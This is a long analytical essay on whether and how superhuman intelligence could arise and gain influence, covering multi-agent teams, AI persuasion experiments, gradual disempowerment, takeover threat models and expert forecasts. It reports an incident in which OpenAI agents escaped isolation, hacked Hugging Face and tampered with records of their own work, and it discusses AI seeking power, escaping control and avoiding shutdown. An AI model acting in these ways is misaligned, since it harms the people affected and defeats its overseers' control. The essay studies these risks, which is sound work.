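Teamwork lowered performance by 0.3% on average across all tasks and forms of team. It helped most with financial analysis, where one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed operations. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three steps by finding the recipe, placing the materials, and crafting. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages. Agents that worked separately did worst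 overall, with an average success rate of 37% compared with 47% for a single agent, because none checked the others' work.

The budgets may not have been equal. Teams with a leader achieved about a third as many successes per thousand tokens as single agents, at almost the same average success rate, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. If so, the results are even worse for teams than they look. Teams also took 58% to 515% more turns, or rounds of reasoning and response.

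Teams usually stopped helping once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain and the overhead of coordination stayed the same. The experiment used models from 2025 or earlier. Single agents have improved a lot since, so teams would probably add less on the same tasks today, though they might still help with harder ones.

Bigger teams weren't always better. One of Google's weaker models did best in teams of seven, and a stronger one gained little beyond five when the team had a leader. Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need about 157 turns for work one agent does in seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) notes that other researchers blame such limits on repeated work, too little diversity and the growing effort of coordination. But the 2025 experiment used at most nine agents, and far larger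 groups can act together, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

### Could general intelligence first appear in a network?

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think general abilities might first appear in a network of narrower AI agents, rather than in the single company-built model that most discussions of AI assume. They call this "patchwork AGI" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do any task people routinely do). An agent that couldn't do part of a job would find another that could, and perhaps pay it. Companies would have a reason to build such networks, because the most powerful model costs too much for routine work and a cheap specialist is often good enough. Shared technical standards already let agents from different developers exchange messages and use the same tools.

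The network could also include people. If they chose its goals and did the difficult thinking, the achievement would be trivial, since people and machines together can already do whatever people can. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network that set its own goals and hired humans only for narrow or physical tasks.

Evans and colleagues go further and argue that the idea of a single mind rising to superhuman intelligence is almost certainly wrong. They say that past leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and they expect the next to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. Their own research also found that reasoning models often produce something like a debate between viewpoints when working on hard problems. Encouraging these debates made the models more accurate, and training that rewarded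 only correct answers made the debates more common.

This evidence supports the value of debate more strongly than the value of networks. If one model can hold the debate by itself, it doesn't need other agents and avoids losing information in messages between them. History is also a limited guide to the value of networks. Humans had to organise into groups because nobody could enlarge a brain, but AI developers can train a bigger model.

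Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. They would also watch for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. A convincing test must give the best single agent as much computing power and time as the whole network, and account for any human help. By that standard, the financial analysis results are promising evidence in one field, while the Minecraft results are evidence against. A network would also have to beat the best human organisations by a wide margin to qualify as a collective superintelligence.

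A preliminary test of combining different models gives the patchwork idea little support. On web research, Kim and colleagues found that mixed teams with a leader scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the strong model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. But these were general-purpose models, and specialists with different skills might complement one another better.

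### How far could better organisation go?

If chips and models stopped improving, people could still improve how agents work together. The results in the table allow a rough estimate of the gain. On average across the six kinds of task, a single agent succeeded 45.5% of the time. Using the best arrangement for each kind, including a single agent where teams did worse, would raise this to 51.4%. Financial analysis accounts for four-fifths of the improvement, and the estimate is somewhat high because it relies on already knowing which arrangement did best.

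Anthropic found larger gains in speed. Running searches in parallel cut the time for complicated research by up to 90%. The company also had an agent test a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's instructions, after which other agents finished their tasks 40% faster. Agents could make many such improvements to one another's work without changing the underlying model. Tomašev and colleagues think a much better method of assigning tasks could suddenly give a network new abilities. The change might go unnoticed for a while because nobody would have trained a new model.

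Larger groups would still need more chips, though not necessarily faster ones. Amdahl's law also limits these groups, because extra agents can't speed up the parts of a job that have to happen in sequence. Those parts include waiting for experiments and anything that one mind has to understand as a whole.

Organisation also can't make up for every weakness in the members. If none of the agents can tell a promising research project from a hopeless one, a committee of them will probably choose badly. A network of today's agents might become superhuman at searching, checking and other work that is easy to divide. It would probably need better individual models to become superhuman in almost every domain, unless the agents learned to build on one another's work as productively as generations of people have, and much faster.

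## How could a superhuman intelligence gain influence over humanity's future?

A superhuman intelligence would not start out with any authority. It might be a program on a company's computers, an unusually gifted person or a well-organised network. To affect humanity's future, it would have to turn its abilities into control over money, machines, institutions or other people's decisions. The argument that it could do this has five premises:

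1. Humans dominate other animals because of what human minds can do.
2. A superhuman intellect would be far better than people at the same things.
3. Those abilities can bring power.
4. People would give it enough opportunity to use them, or would fail to stop it.
5. It would use them to gain lasting influence, or the people directing it would.

The second premise follows from Bostrom's definition, but people dispute the others. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* lists self-improvement, planning, persuading people, hacking, inventing technology and earning money as the abilities that would matter most. One ability can lead to another, since money buys chips and a persuaded employee can provide access that a hacker can't get.

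Human history supports the first premise less directly than it seems to. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for most of that time it was fairly rare. People became dominant only after they developed farming, writing and industry. An AI would not have to repeat that history, because developers train it on much of what people have written down. It would still depend on people's factories and power stations, at least at first.

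The argument that a superhuman intelligence could gain influence over humanity's future concerns a gap in intelligence much larger than any between two people. The cleverest physicists rarely run countries, but this suggests only that a modest advantage in intelligence doesn't bring much power.

Bostrom argues that an AI might seek power even if it didn't value power for its own sake. Whatever its goal, it could usually achieve more with extra resources, and it could achieve little if someone switched it off. This reasoning applies to a system that pursues goals over a long period, and much less to one that finishes its task and stops.

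### Decisive and major strategic advantage

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Suppose two AI companies are four months apart, and the leader's progress becomes ten times faster because AI has taken over its research. In the next four months, the leader will make as much progress as it would have made in 40 months at the old pace. Its rival will still be four months behind on the calendar, but its systems may be more than three years behind in ability. Without such an acceleration, which may never happen, a four-month lead is probably too small to matter much.

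A large lead doesn't guarantee domination, because the leader has to use it before others catch up. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not take over the world. It had few bombs at first, and its government had moral and political reasons to hold back that an AI might not share.

An AI could also do great harm without dominating humanity. Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, therefore proposes the weaker idea of a major strategic advantage, which is enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". An AI that killed hundreds of millions of people before somebody destroyed it would have had a major advantage but not a decisive one.

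The lower threshold also affects when an AI might act. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) points out that an AI might turn on its makers just to gain more freedom or to protect itself from more powerful AIs. If it expected a stronger rival soon, it might act early, even with a poor chance of success. That could still be a catastrophe, but people would be more likely to survive it and learn from it.

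### Persuasion

The best evidence on any of the abilities Bostrom describes concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

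The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and practised with a tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with control | AI's lead |
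|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The AI also persuaded 48% of the people who initially opposed the proposal, while the different groups of humans persuaded 24% to 34%.

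The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It wrote replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under these limits, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across all groups this number predicted persuasive effect very well. Accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well, and participants could hardly tell them apart. In Bostrom's terms, the AI's advantage looks more like speed superintelligence than quality superintelligence.

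In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a real £1 bonus after a conversation about Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised 21 pence more per person and professional canvassers raised about 7 pence more.

These effects faded quickly. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Neither the human persuaders' effect nor the effect on a new donation was still detectable. Repeated conversations might preserve the change, but the researchers didn't test that. A persuader would also have to get people to talk for 14 minutes without paying them, and might do worse against a friend or doctor the listener already trusts.

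In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The new results don't refute this, because people often give to charity willingly, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from handing over a password or helping an AI escape. But the results make it harder to argue that human experts are already close to the limit of persuasion in general.

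### Hacking, research, money and planning

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to do cybersecurity tests in isolation coordinated with one another and gained unauthorised access to the internet. According to Chan and colleagues, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with records of their own work. The incident shows that AI systems can already cooperate outside their developer's limits and harm a real company. It doesn't show that the agents wanted lasting power, because their assigned work was hacking and METR's investigation concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

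Chan and colleagues use the incident to illustrate the loss of human oversight, one of three ways they say an intelligence explosion could cause harm. As AI takes over more research, people may lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. A system with goals its developers didn't intend could then pass those goals on to its successors. More capable agents might also keep running on computers their developer doesn't control, where they would be difficult to shut down. Chan and colleagues warn that, at the extreme, the result could be human extinction.

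AI's scientific ability is growing unevenly. AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research, and in some situations they predict more accurately which research ideas will succeed. But they still struggle with complicated debugging. Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give people more time to respond. Inventions bring power only after someone has built and used them.

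Earning money may be the easiest ability for an AI to use openly, because people would welcome an AI that did useful work. The income would at first belong to the AI's owner, so the AI could use it only if it deceived the owner or was allowed to make spending decisions.

Planning may bring less power in human affairs than it does in chess. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully beat teams of trained humans at forecasting political events such as elections, because much of the outcome depends on chance. If they are right, even a superhuman planner couldn't rely on a long chain of events going as expected. It might still do better than people by preparing for many outcomes and reacting faster.

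### Influence that people hand over

People might willingly give an AI power, so it wouldn't need to take it. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) describes a cycle in which AI systems make up a growing part of the economy, giving companies more reason to develop them and let them make decisions. An AI that gradually gained power like this might later find a way to gain much more.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if AI's abilities never jump suddenly and no AI tries to seize power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought. Consumer spending is about 70% of the American economy, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. You can buy a coffee because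 farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and you can afford it because somebody pays for your work.

If machines did the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence would weaken. A company might let AI choose suppliers, then employees, then investments. Each decision could be sensible, because a competitor that insisted on human approval would be slower. People would have less reason to train for jobs that AI might soon take, so fewer of them could take the work back later. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies could use some of their profits to lobby against limits on AI.

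A superhuman intelligence could gain influence over humanity's future while people were getting richer. Suppose human spending starts at 90% of an economy and grows 2% a year while the whole economy grows 10%. After thirty years, people would be spending about 80% more, but their share of the economy would have fallen to about 9%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic needs.

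Governments that live on oil revenue give some idea of what happens when a state needs little from its citizens. Many are undemocratic, but Norway is a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. People who can't work also keep some influence today, because they can vote and have legal rights. It is harder to say whether those protections would last if almost nobody's work were needed, because no country has been in that situation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual scenarios also assume uninterrupted AI progress, and a long pause would give people time to change course.

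This argument does not yet show that humans would lose all influence, because people own AI systems and the profits would still pay for what some people want. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for its owners to supervise, and that some systems might effectively own themselves. If the owners did stay in control, however, a very small group could end up ruling.

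### A few people with a superhuman system

Another of the three kinds of harm that Chan and colleagues describe is the erosion of checks on power. Someone who wants to seize a country today needs many people's help. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can leak plans, and workers can strike. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the main functions of a state could reduce the cooperation needed to take or keep power. People with secret access to an advanced system could also use it to persuade important decision-makers.

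A government might also use an intelligence explosion to turn a small military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who expected this might threaten or attack that government first, so even a false belief that one country was about to pull ahead could be dangerous.

If many people had access to similar AI systems, a small charity could compete with richer organisations in a public argument, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest. But the companies supplying the systems could still decide which positions their AI would argue for.

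### Enhanced people and emulations

Genetically enhanced people would gain influence much more slowly, because they would have to grow up and couldn't copy themselves. Most would probably become influential in the usual ways, by starting companies, doing research or winning elections. Other people would have decades to get used to them and change the law if necessary. The main risk might be a lasting upper class, if only rich families could afford the technology.

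An adult with a powerful implant could act sooner, but would still be one person with limited time. They would also have advantages that no AI has, including the right to vote, own property and hold office. These would make it easier to gain influence through existing institutions and less necessary to fight them openly.

Enhanced people would be easier to understand than an AI because they would have human motives, such as affection, loyalty and a wish to be admired. An AI's motives come from its training, and nobody can yet check them reliably. Human motives do not guarantee safety, though, since people with those motives have become dictators.

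A brain emulation would begin with human motives but could otherwise behave more like an AI. A thousand copies of an ambitious politician might cooperate better than a thousand different politicians. If each copy could vote, whoever owned them could win an election by buying enough computers. The first emulations would be too expensive for this, at thousands of dollars an hour per copy. The owner of the computers could also pause or edit them. Editing could change an emulation's values, so its human origin would become less reassuring over time.

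### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they deny that this must give AI systems much power. They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and they think people owe theirs to knowledge and tools rather than to biology. In this view, AI is another tool, like electricity, and people who use it will remain about as capable as the AI. Their organisations can give each system only the access it needs, check its work, and install automatic cut-offs.

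In chess, a human partner now adds almost nothing to an AI, but they see the game as an exception because it rewards fast calculation and few real tasks do. The persuasion experiments weaken this argument somewhat, since speed gave AI the advantage there too. But the debaters had no AI help during the conversations, so the experiments didn't test people using AI as a tool.

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to hurt companies that keep humans in control, and this is largely where Narayanan and Kapoor disagree. They expect companies with poor control over their AI to lose out because it will make too many mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo did well while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. This is good evidence where failures are visible and hurt the company responsible, but weaker evidence about a system that does its job well while people slowly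 lose the ability to overrule it.

The physical and social world also limits how quickly AI can gain influence. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first power station, until they redesigned their factories. The program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars needed more than twenty years because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Experiments on people and organisations are even harder to speed up. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, even if it has learned to improve itself.

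AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread of advanced AI and the strict speed limits. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that attackers are an important exception, because they don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about their remaining kind of harm, in which AI's capabilities grow faster than society can adapt. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Attackers still need materials, equipment and practical skill, which governments can make harder to get, for example by requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

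In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan note that for years automated programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone could download these programs, and they became a normal part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. But fifteen-year-olds could bring down major websites on the early internet before defences improved, and many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly protected. AI models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, which makes a monopoly less likely but gives more attackers access.

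These objections make a quick takeover by one system look considerably harder. Chan and colleagues share some of these doubts, since experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow even a generally superhuman AI, and AI could also speed up safety research. The objections are weaker against a major strategic advantage, because one attack on a badly defended target could cause a catastrophe. Slow adoption doesn't prevent gradual disempowerment, which could happen through adoption over several decades.

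### The benefits

Great influence could also do much good. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other technologies years or decades sooner, perhaps including manufacturing atom by atom. If a disease kills half a million people a year, finding a cure ten years earlier could save up to five million lives. It would save fewer if trials were slow or if patients couldn't get the treatment, as happens with malaria, which still kills people although doctors know how to cure it.

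AI might also improve collective decisions. Persuasive systems could leave citizens better informed if their claims were accurate, and AI can help people with different political views find common ground. A superhuman adviser could have a large and lasting influence on a government, even if the government remained free to reject its advice. To keep that freedom, the government would need enough people who could still judge the advice, as well as other ways to get the work done if they rejected it.

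## How likely is it, and do several routes raise the odds?

A superhuman intelligence will shape humanity's future only if several uncertain things all happen. One way to estimate the odds is to give each of them a probability and multiply. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, does this with Vinge's prediction, which he splits into three events:

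- **A:** Within 100 years, people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- **B:** Those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence, until they are far more intelligent than people.
- **C:** This transforms the world so much that the human era ends.

C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does, so

p(C) = p(A) × p(B|A) × p(C|B)

where p(B|A) is the probability of B if A has happened. Nielsen doesn't argue for a single value at any step. He looks for the range that a reasonable person could defend, given how little anyone understands about brains or intelligence. Putting A at 1% would require some deep insight into why machines can't think as people do. Putting it at 99% would mean ruling out both a hidden obstacle and a major collapse of civilisation. People are usually too sure of themselves, he adds, and he cites a 1960 experiment in which people who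 were certain they could spell a word got it right only 80% of the time.

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| B, if A happens | 10–90% | 20–80% |
| C, if B happens | 20–90% | 30–80% |
| All three | 0.2–73% | 1–51% |

Even the lowest probabilities Nielsen allows at each step give a one in 500 chance of the singularity. He concludes that anyone who calls it nonsense needs to explain why one of these numbers should be far lower.

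The chain covers only AI that improves itself quickly. A reader commented that human-level programs might transform the world without B, because their owners could copy them instantly and run them fast. Nielsen agreed. His estimate therefore leaves out slower progress in AI as well as all the biological routes.

### Does adding steps lower the answer?

Several readers objected that the answer depends on how finely one divides the argument. One divided it into nine steps, including that chips must improve enough, that somebody with the right program must also have the right hardware and want to combine them, and that the law must let the program rewrite itself. If a reasonable person can give each step a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, the combined probability can range from one in a billion to 39%.

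Nielsen replied that dividing a step into parts doesn't change its overall probability, so the probabilities of the parts must multiply to that number. If A has a 10% chance and consists of three equally likely parts, each part must have a 46% chance, not 10%. Anyone who gives low probabilities to many small steps must also accept what they imply together. Part of the reader's chain implied that once somebody had designed a working AI, there was a 99% chance that nobody would implement the design, which Nielsen thought no reasonable person could believe.

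He is right about the arithmetic, but people don't give consistent probabilities. Another reader suggested asking someone for the probability of an event, then for the probability of each step towards it, and predicted that the answers wouldn't match. If people avoid numbers below 10% or above 90%, each extra step adds another error. Nielsen's range has this problem. If he had applied his 10–90% rule directly to C, his lower limit would have been 10% instead of 0.2%. His figures are weak evidence of how likely the singularity is. The exercise is more useful for helping doubters find out which step they doubt.

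### The argument from several routes

Nielsen's steps all have to happen, whereas Vinge's routes are alternatives. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that an outcome that needs several conditions at once is at most as probable as the least likely of them, while an outcome that needs only one of several conditions is at least as probable as the most likely. This is why having several routes gave Vinge confidence, and Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that if one path is blocked, people can still progress along another.

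If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − p)

If the routes are independent, multiplying their chances of failure gives the chance that they all fail. Suppose, for illustration, that brain emulation and genetics each have a 5% chance of producing superhuman intelligence this century, and brain-computer interfaces have a 2% chance. All three then fail with probability 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 88.4%, which leaves an 11.6% chance that at least one succeeds. How much this adds to the overall odds depends on how likely one thinks AI is to produce superhuman intelligence.

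| Chance that AI succeeds | Chance that any route succeeds | Added by the other routes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 11 points |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 30% | 38% | 8 points |
| 80% | 82% | 2 points |

The other routes matter only if AI fails, so they add 11.6% × (1 − the chance that AI succeeds). They add little for someone who expects AI to succeed. But someone who gives AI a 2% chance and accepts the other numbers should put the chance of superhuman intelligence by any route at about 13%, more than six times as high.

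An AI sceptic might not accept those estimates for the other routes. Nobody has shown that genetics or an implant can take a person far beyond the human range, and a faithful copy of a human brain is probably decades away. With 1% for emulation, 1% for genetics and 0.5% for interfaces, the sceptic's total falls from 13% to about 4%. I left groups out of the calculation because a superhuman network of AI agents would probably need much better AI models, so counting it separately would partly count AI twice.

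Sotala makes a similar argument about a later step, in which an AI gains power. Critics often complain that stories about dangerous AI need a long series of events to go a particular way. He replies that several pathways might each be enough, so blocking one won't keep AI under control. An AI might escape. Its owners might release it to make money, to keep up with a competitor, or because they trusted it. Or it might remain officially confined but give a company advice so good that no employee dared to reject it. If these three possibilities each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 49%. A single step in a chain like Nielsen's can therefore be more likely than any one of the ways it could happen.

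Sotala adds that an AI wouldn't have to be superhuman in every domain to be dangerous. Being extremely good at cyberwarfare, biological weapons or manipulating people might be enough. This makes an AI catastrophe more likely, but it doesn't make superhuman intelligence in Bostrom's sense more likely.

### What the routes have in common

The formula wrongly assumes that the routes would fail independently, when a single cause could stop them all. Civilisation might collapse, governments might ban every attempt to create a superhuman mind, or there might be a ceiling of the kind Good considered, which no mind could exceed, whatever it was made of.

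If the routes aren't independent, the total probability could be anywhere from that of the most likely route to the sum of them all. That range is 30% to 42% for the person who puts AI at 30%, and 5% to 14% for the person who puts it at 2%.

The reason for someone's doubts can change the combined odds. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that no mind can greatly exceed the best human minds. If she is wrong, she gives AI a 20% chance, emulation and genetics 50% each, and interfaces 20%. The routes then have the same overall probabilities as before, at 2%, 5%, 5% and 2%. But the chance that at least one succeeds is only 8.4%, compared with 13.3% if the routes were independent, because a limit on minds would block them all. Vinge's argument works better against someone who doubts only machines.

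Ignoring such connections can produce a misleading estimate of the overall risk. According to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland consulted 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On the present course, the experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Eighteen independent 10% risks would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but the researchers warn against combining the figures this way because the categories overlap and the scenarios may affect one another.

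The failure of one route could make another more likely. If governments banned advanced AI but allowed genetics and brain research, money and talented people might move into those fields. The combined probability would then be higher than the formula gives.

Timing makes the slower routes less important. If AI became superhuman in 2045, a genetic method that would have worked in 2070 could no longer affect whether superhuman intelligence appears this century. The slower routes would matter more if AI stopped improving just short of the superhuman level. It might still be good enough to trace the connections in a brain or find the genes that affect intelligence, and could then help another route succeed.

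### When do forecasters expect human-level AI?

Most forecasts concern only Nielsen's first step, and they define it very differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good records on shorter-term questions).

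AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the latest survey, which the group published in September 2026, but the 1,580 researchers in the survey's analysis answered in December 2024. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

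| Survey | What AI must be able to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Beat a top-tenth professional at 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if it happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
| AI Impacts, question about tasks | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
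| AI Impacts, question about jobs | Make every occupation fully automatable | 50% by 2098 |
| Cybernews | Do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person | 22% say it exists already; another 24% expect it within two years |

The Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to estimate the probability that more than half of the panel would *agree* that such AI existed, which is not quite the same as the probability that it will exist. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it previously corrected its description of another question after readers pointed out that it had presented a forecast of panelists' votes as an ordinary probability.

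The experts' answers also imply forecasts for earlier dates. Assuming the panel eventually agrees, the median expert gives a 25% chance that it will do so by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that the panel ever agrees gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

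The 56-year gap between the answers to the two AI Impacts questions is hard to explain, because machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may have contributed. Respondents also give only a few combinations of year and probability, so analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgement. A date such as 2042 therefore depends partly on the wording of the question and the statistical methods used.

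The estimate also depends on who answers. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and its sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who tend to expect faster progress and now publish less at the conferences it draws on. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found that company researchers and academics agreed that AI could improve itself recursively, but the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Company researchers have the advantage of seeing unreleased models, but they also chose to work at companies whose plans depend on rapid progress.

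### How likely is the step beyond human level?

Far fewer people have estimated the chance of superhuman intelligence, and fewer still the chance that it gains lasting influence. *2022 AI expert survey results*, from an earlier edition of the AI Impacts survey, reports that the median researcher gave a 60% chance that machines would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of reaching human level. The median researcher also gave an "about even chance" that an argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct. These answers are compatible because machines could become vastly better gradually.

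In the Cybernews poll, 5.9% said that superintelligence already exists and 20.6% expected it in six to ten years. The poll defined it as a system considerably better than the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, which is a lower standard than Bostrom's "practically every field". Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* adds that 69.6% think superintelligence will require a technological breakthrough, compared with just over half for human-level AI. If it does, its arrival date is harder to predict from current trends.

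Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about an intelligence explosion that eventually continues without people. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Nearly all were willing to discuss an explosion as a natural consequence of such automation, though they disagreed about when and how fast it would happen.

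The interviews are better for understanding researchers' reasons than for estimating how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers about self-improvement, and asked participants to recommend others who had thought deeply about the subject. They also asked about worries rather than probabilities, and a risk can be urgent even if unlikely.

Chan and colleagues are similarly careful. They mention tentative extrapolations in which AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, but don't put a probability on an intelligence explosion. Tadepalli's 49%, from his study of automated research, isn't the probability of one either.

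*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, describes in detail a much faster future in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman before the end of 2027. Field and colleagues say it has gained traction among AI researchers. But it is one possible course of events, and a detailed story can feel more likely than it is.

The closest thing to a forecast of AI's influence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040. Its scale classed electricity as a "technology of the century" and agriculture as a "technology of the millennium". The top level, "technology of the epoch", was for something comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching that level by 2040, and superforecasters gave it 8.5%. Both groups thought the electricity level most likely, at about 35%.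 The question comes close to what Vinge and Good had in mind, though AI might conceivably reach the top level without being superhuman in almost every domain, and a superhuman AI might not have its full effect by 2040.

Combining several surveys gives a very rough estimate for the whole century. The institute's experts imply about a 60% chance of human-level AI by 2065. Multiplying that by the 60% chance that machines become vastly better within the following 30 years gives a 36% chance of superhuman AI by 2095. If Nielsen's moderate range of 30–80% for the chance that such AI transforms the world is right, the chance of both is 11–29%. This calculation mixes different groups of people and different definitions, so it shows only that an answer well above 10% doesn't require extreme assumptions. It also leaves out human-level AI that arrives after 2065, which would raise the total.

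Surveys about catastrophe are another partial check. In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The mean was 18%. These figures cover only the worst outcomes, so the chance that AI has an enormous influence of any kind should be higher. But some respondents may have been thinking of a war or an engineered disease in which AI was only a tool.

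Researchers disagree very widely about the odds. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports on a survey of 50 Nordic researchers on the risk of a similar catastrophe before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put it at 60–80%. Others thought it was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to estimate it, so few of them would defend an average of the answers.

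### How have earlier forecasts fared?

The earliest forecasts of superhuman machines were far too optimistic. I. J. Good thought that somebody would probably build one in the twentieth century, and many AI enthusiasts before Vinge made predictions that failed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a pattern called the moving horizon, in which forecasters place human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they are asked. If this pattern fully explained the forecasts, they would tell us very little, but the evidence for it comes from a limited set of predictions.

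The AI Impacts surveys don't fit this pattern well. If the forecast always stayed the same number of years away, its date would move one year later each year. Instead, the date by which researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task moved earlier, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says that nearly all the questions had stayed the same since 2016, so changes in wording can't explain most of the movement.

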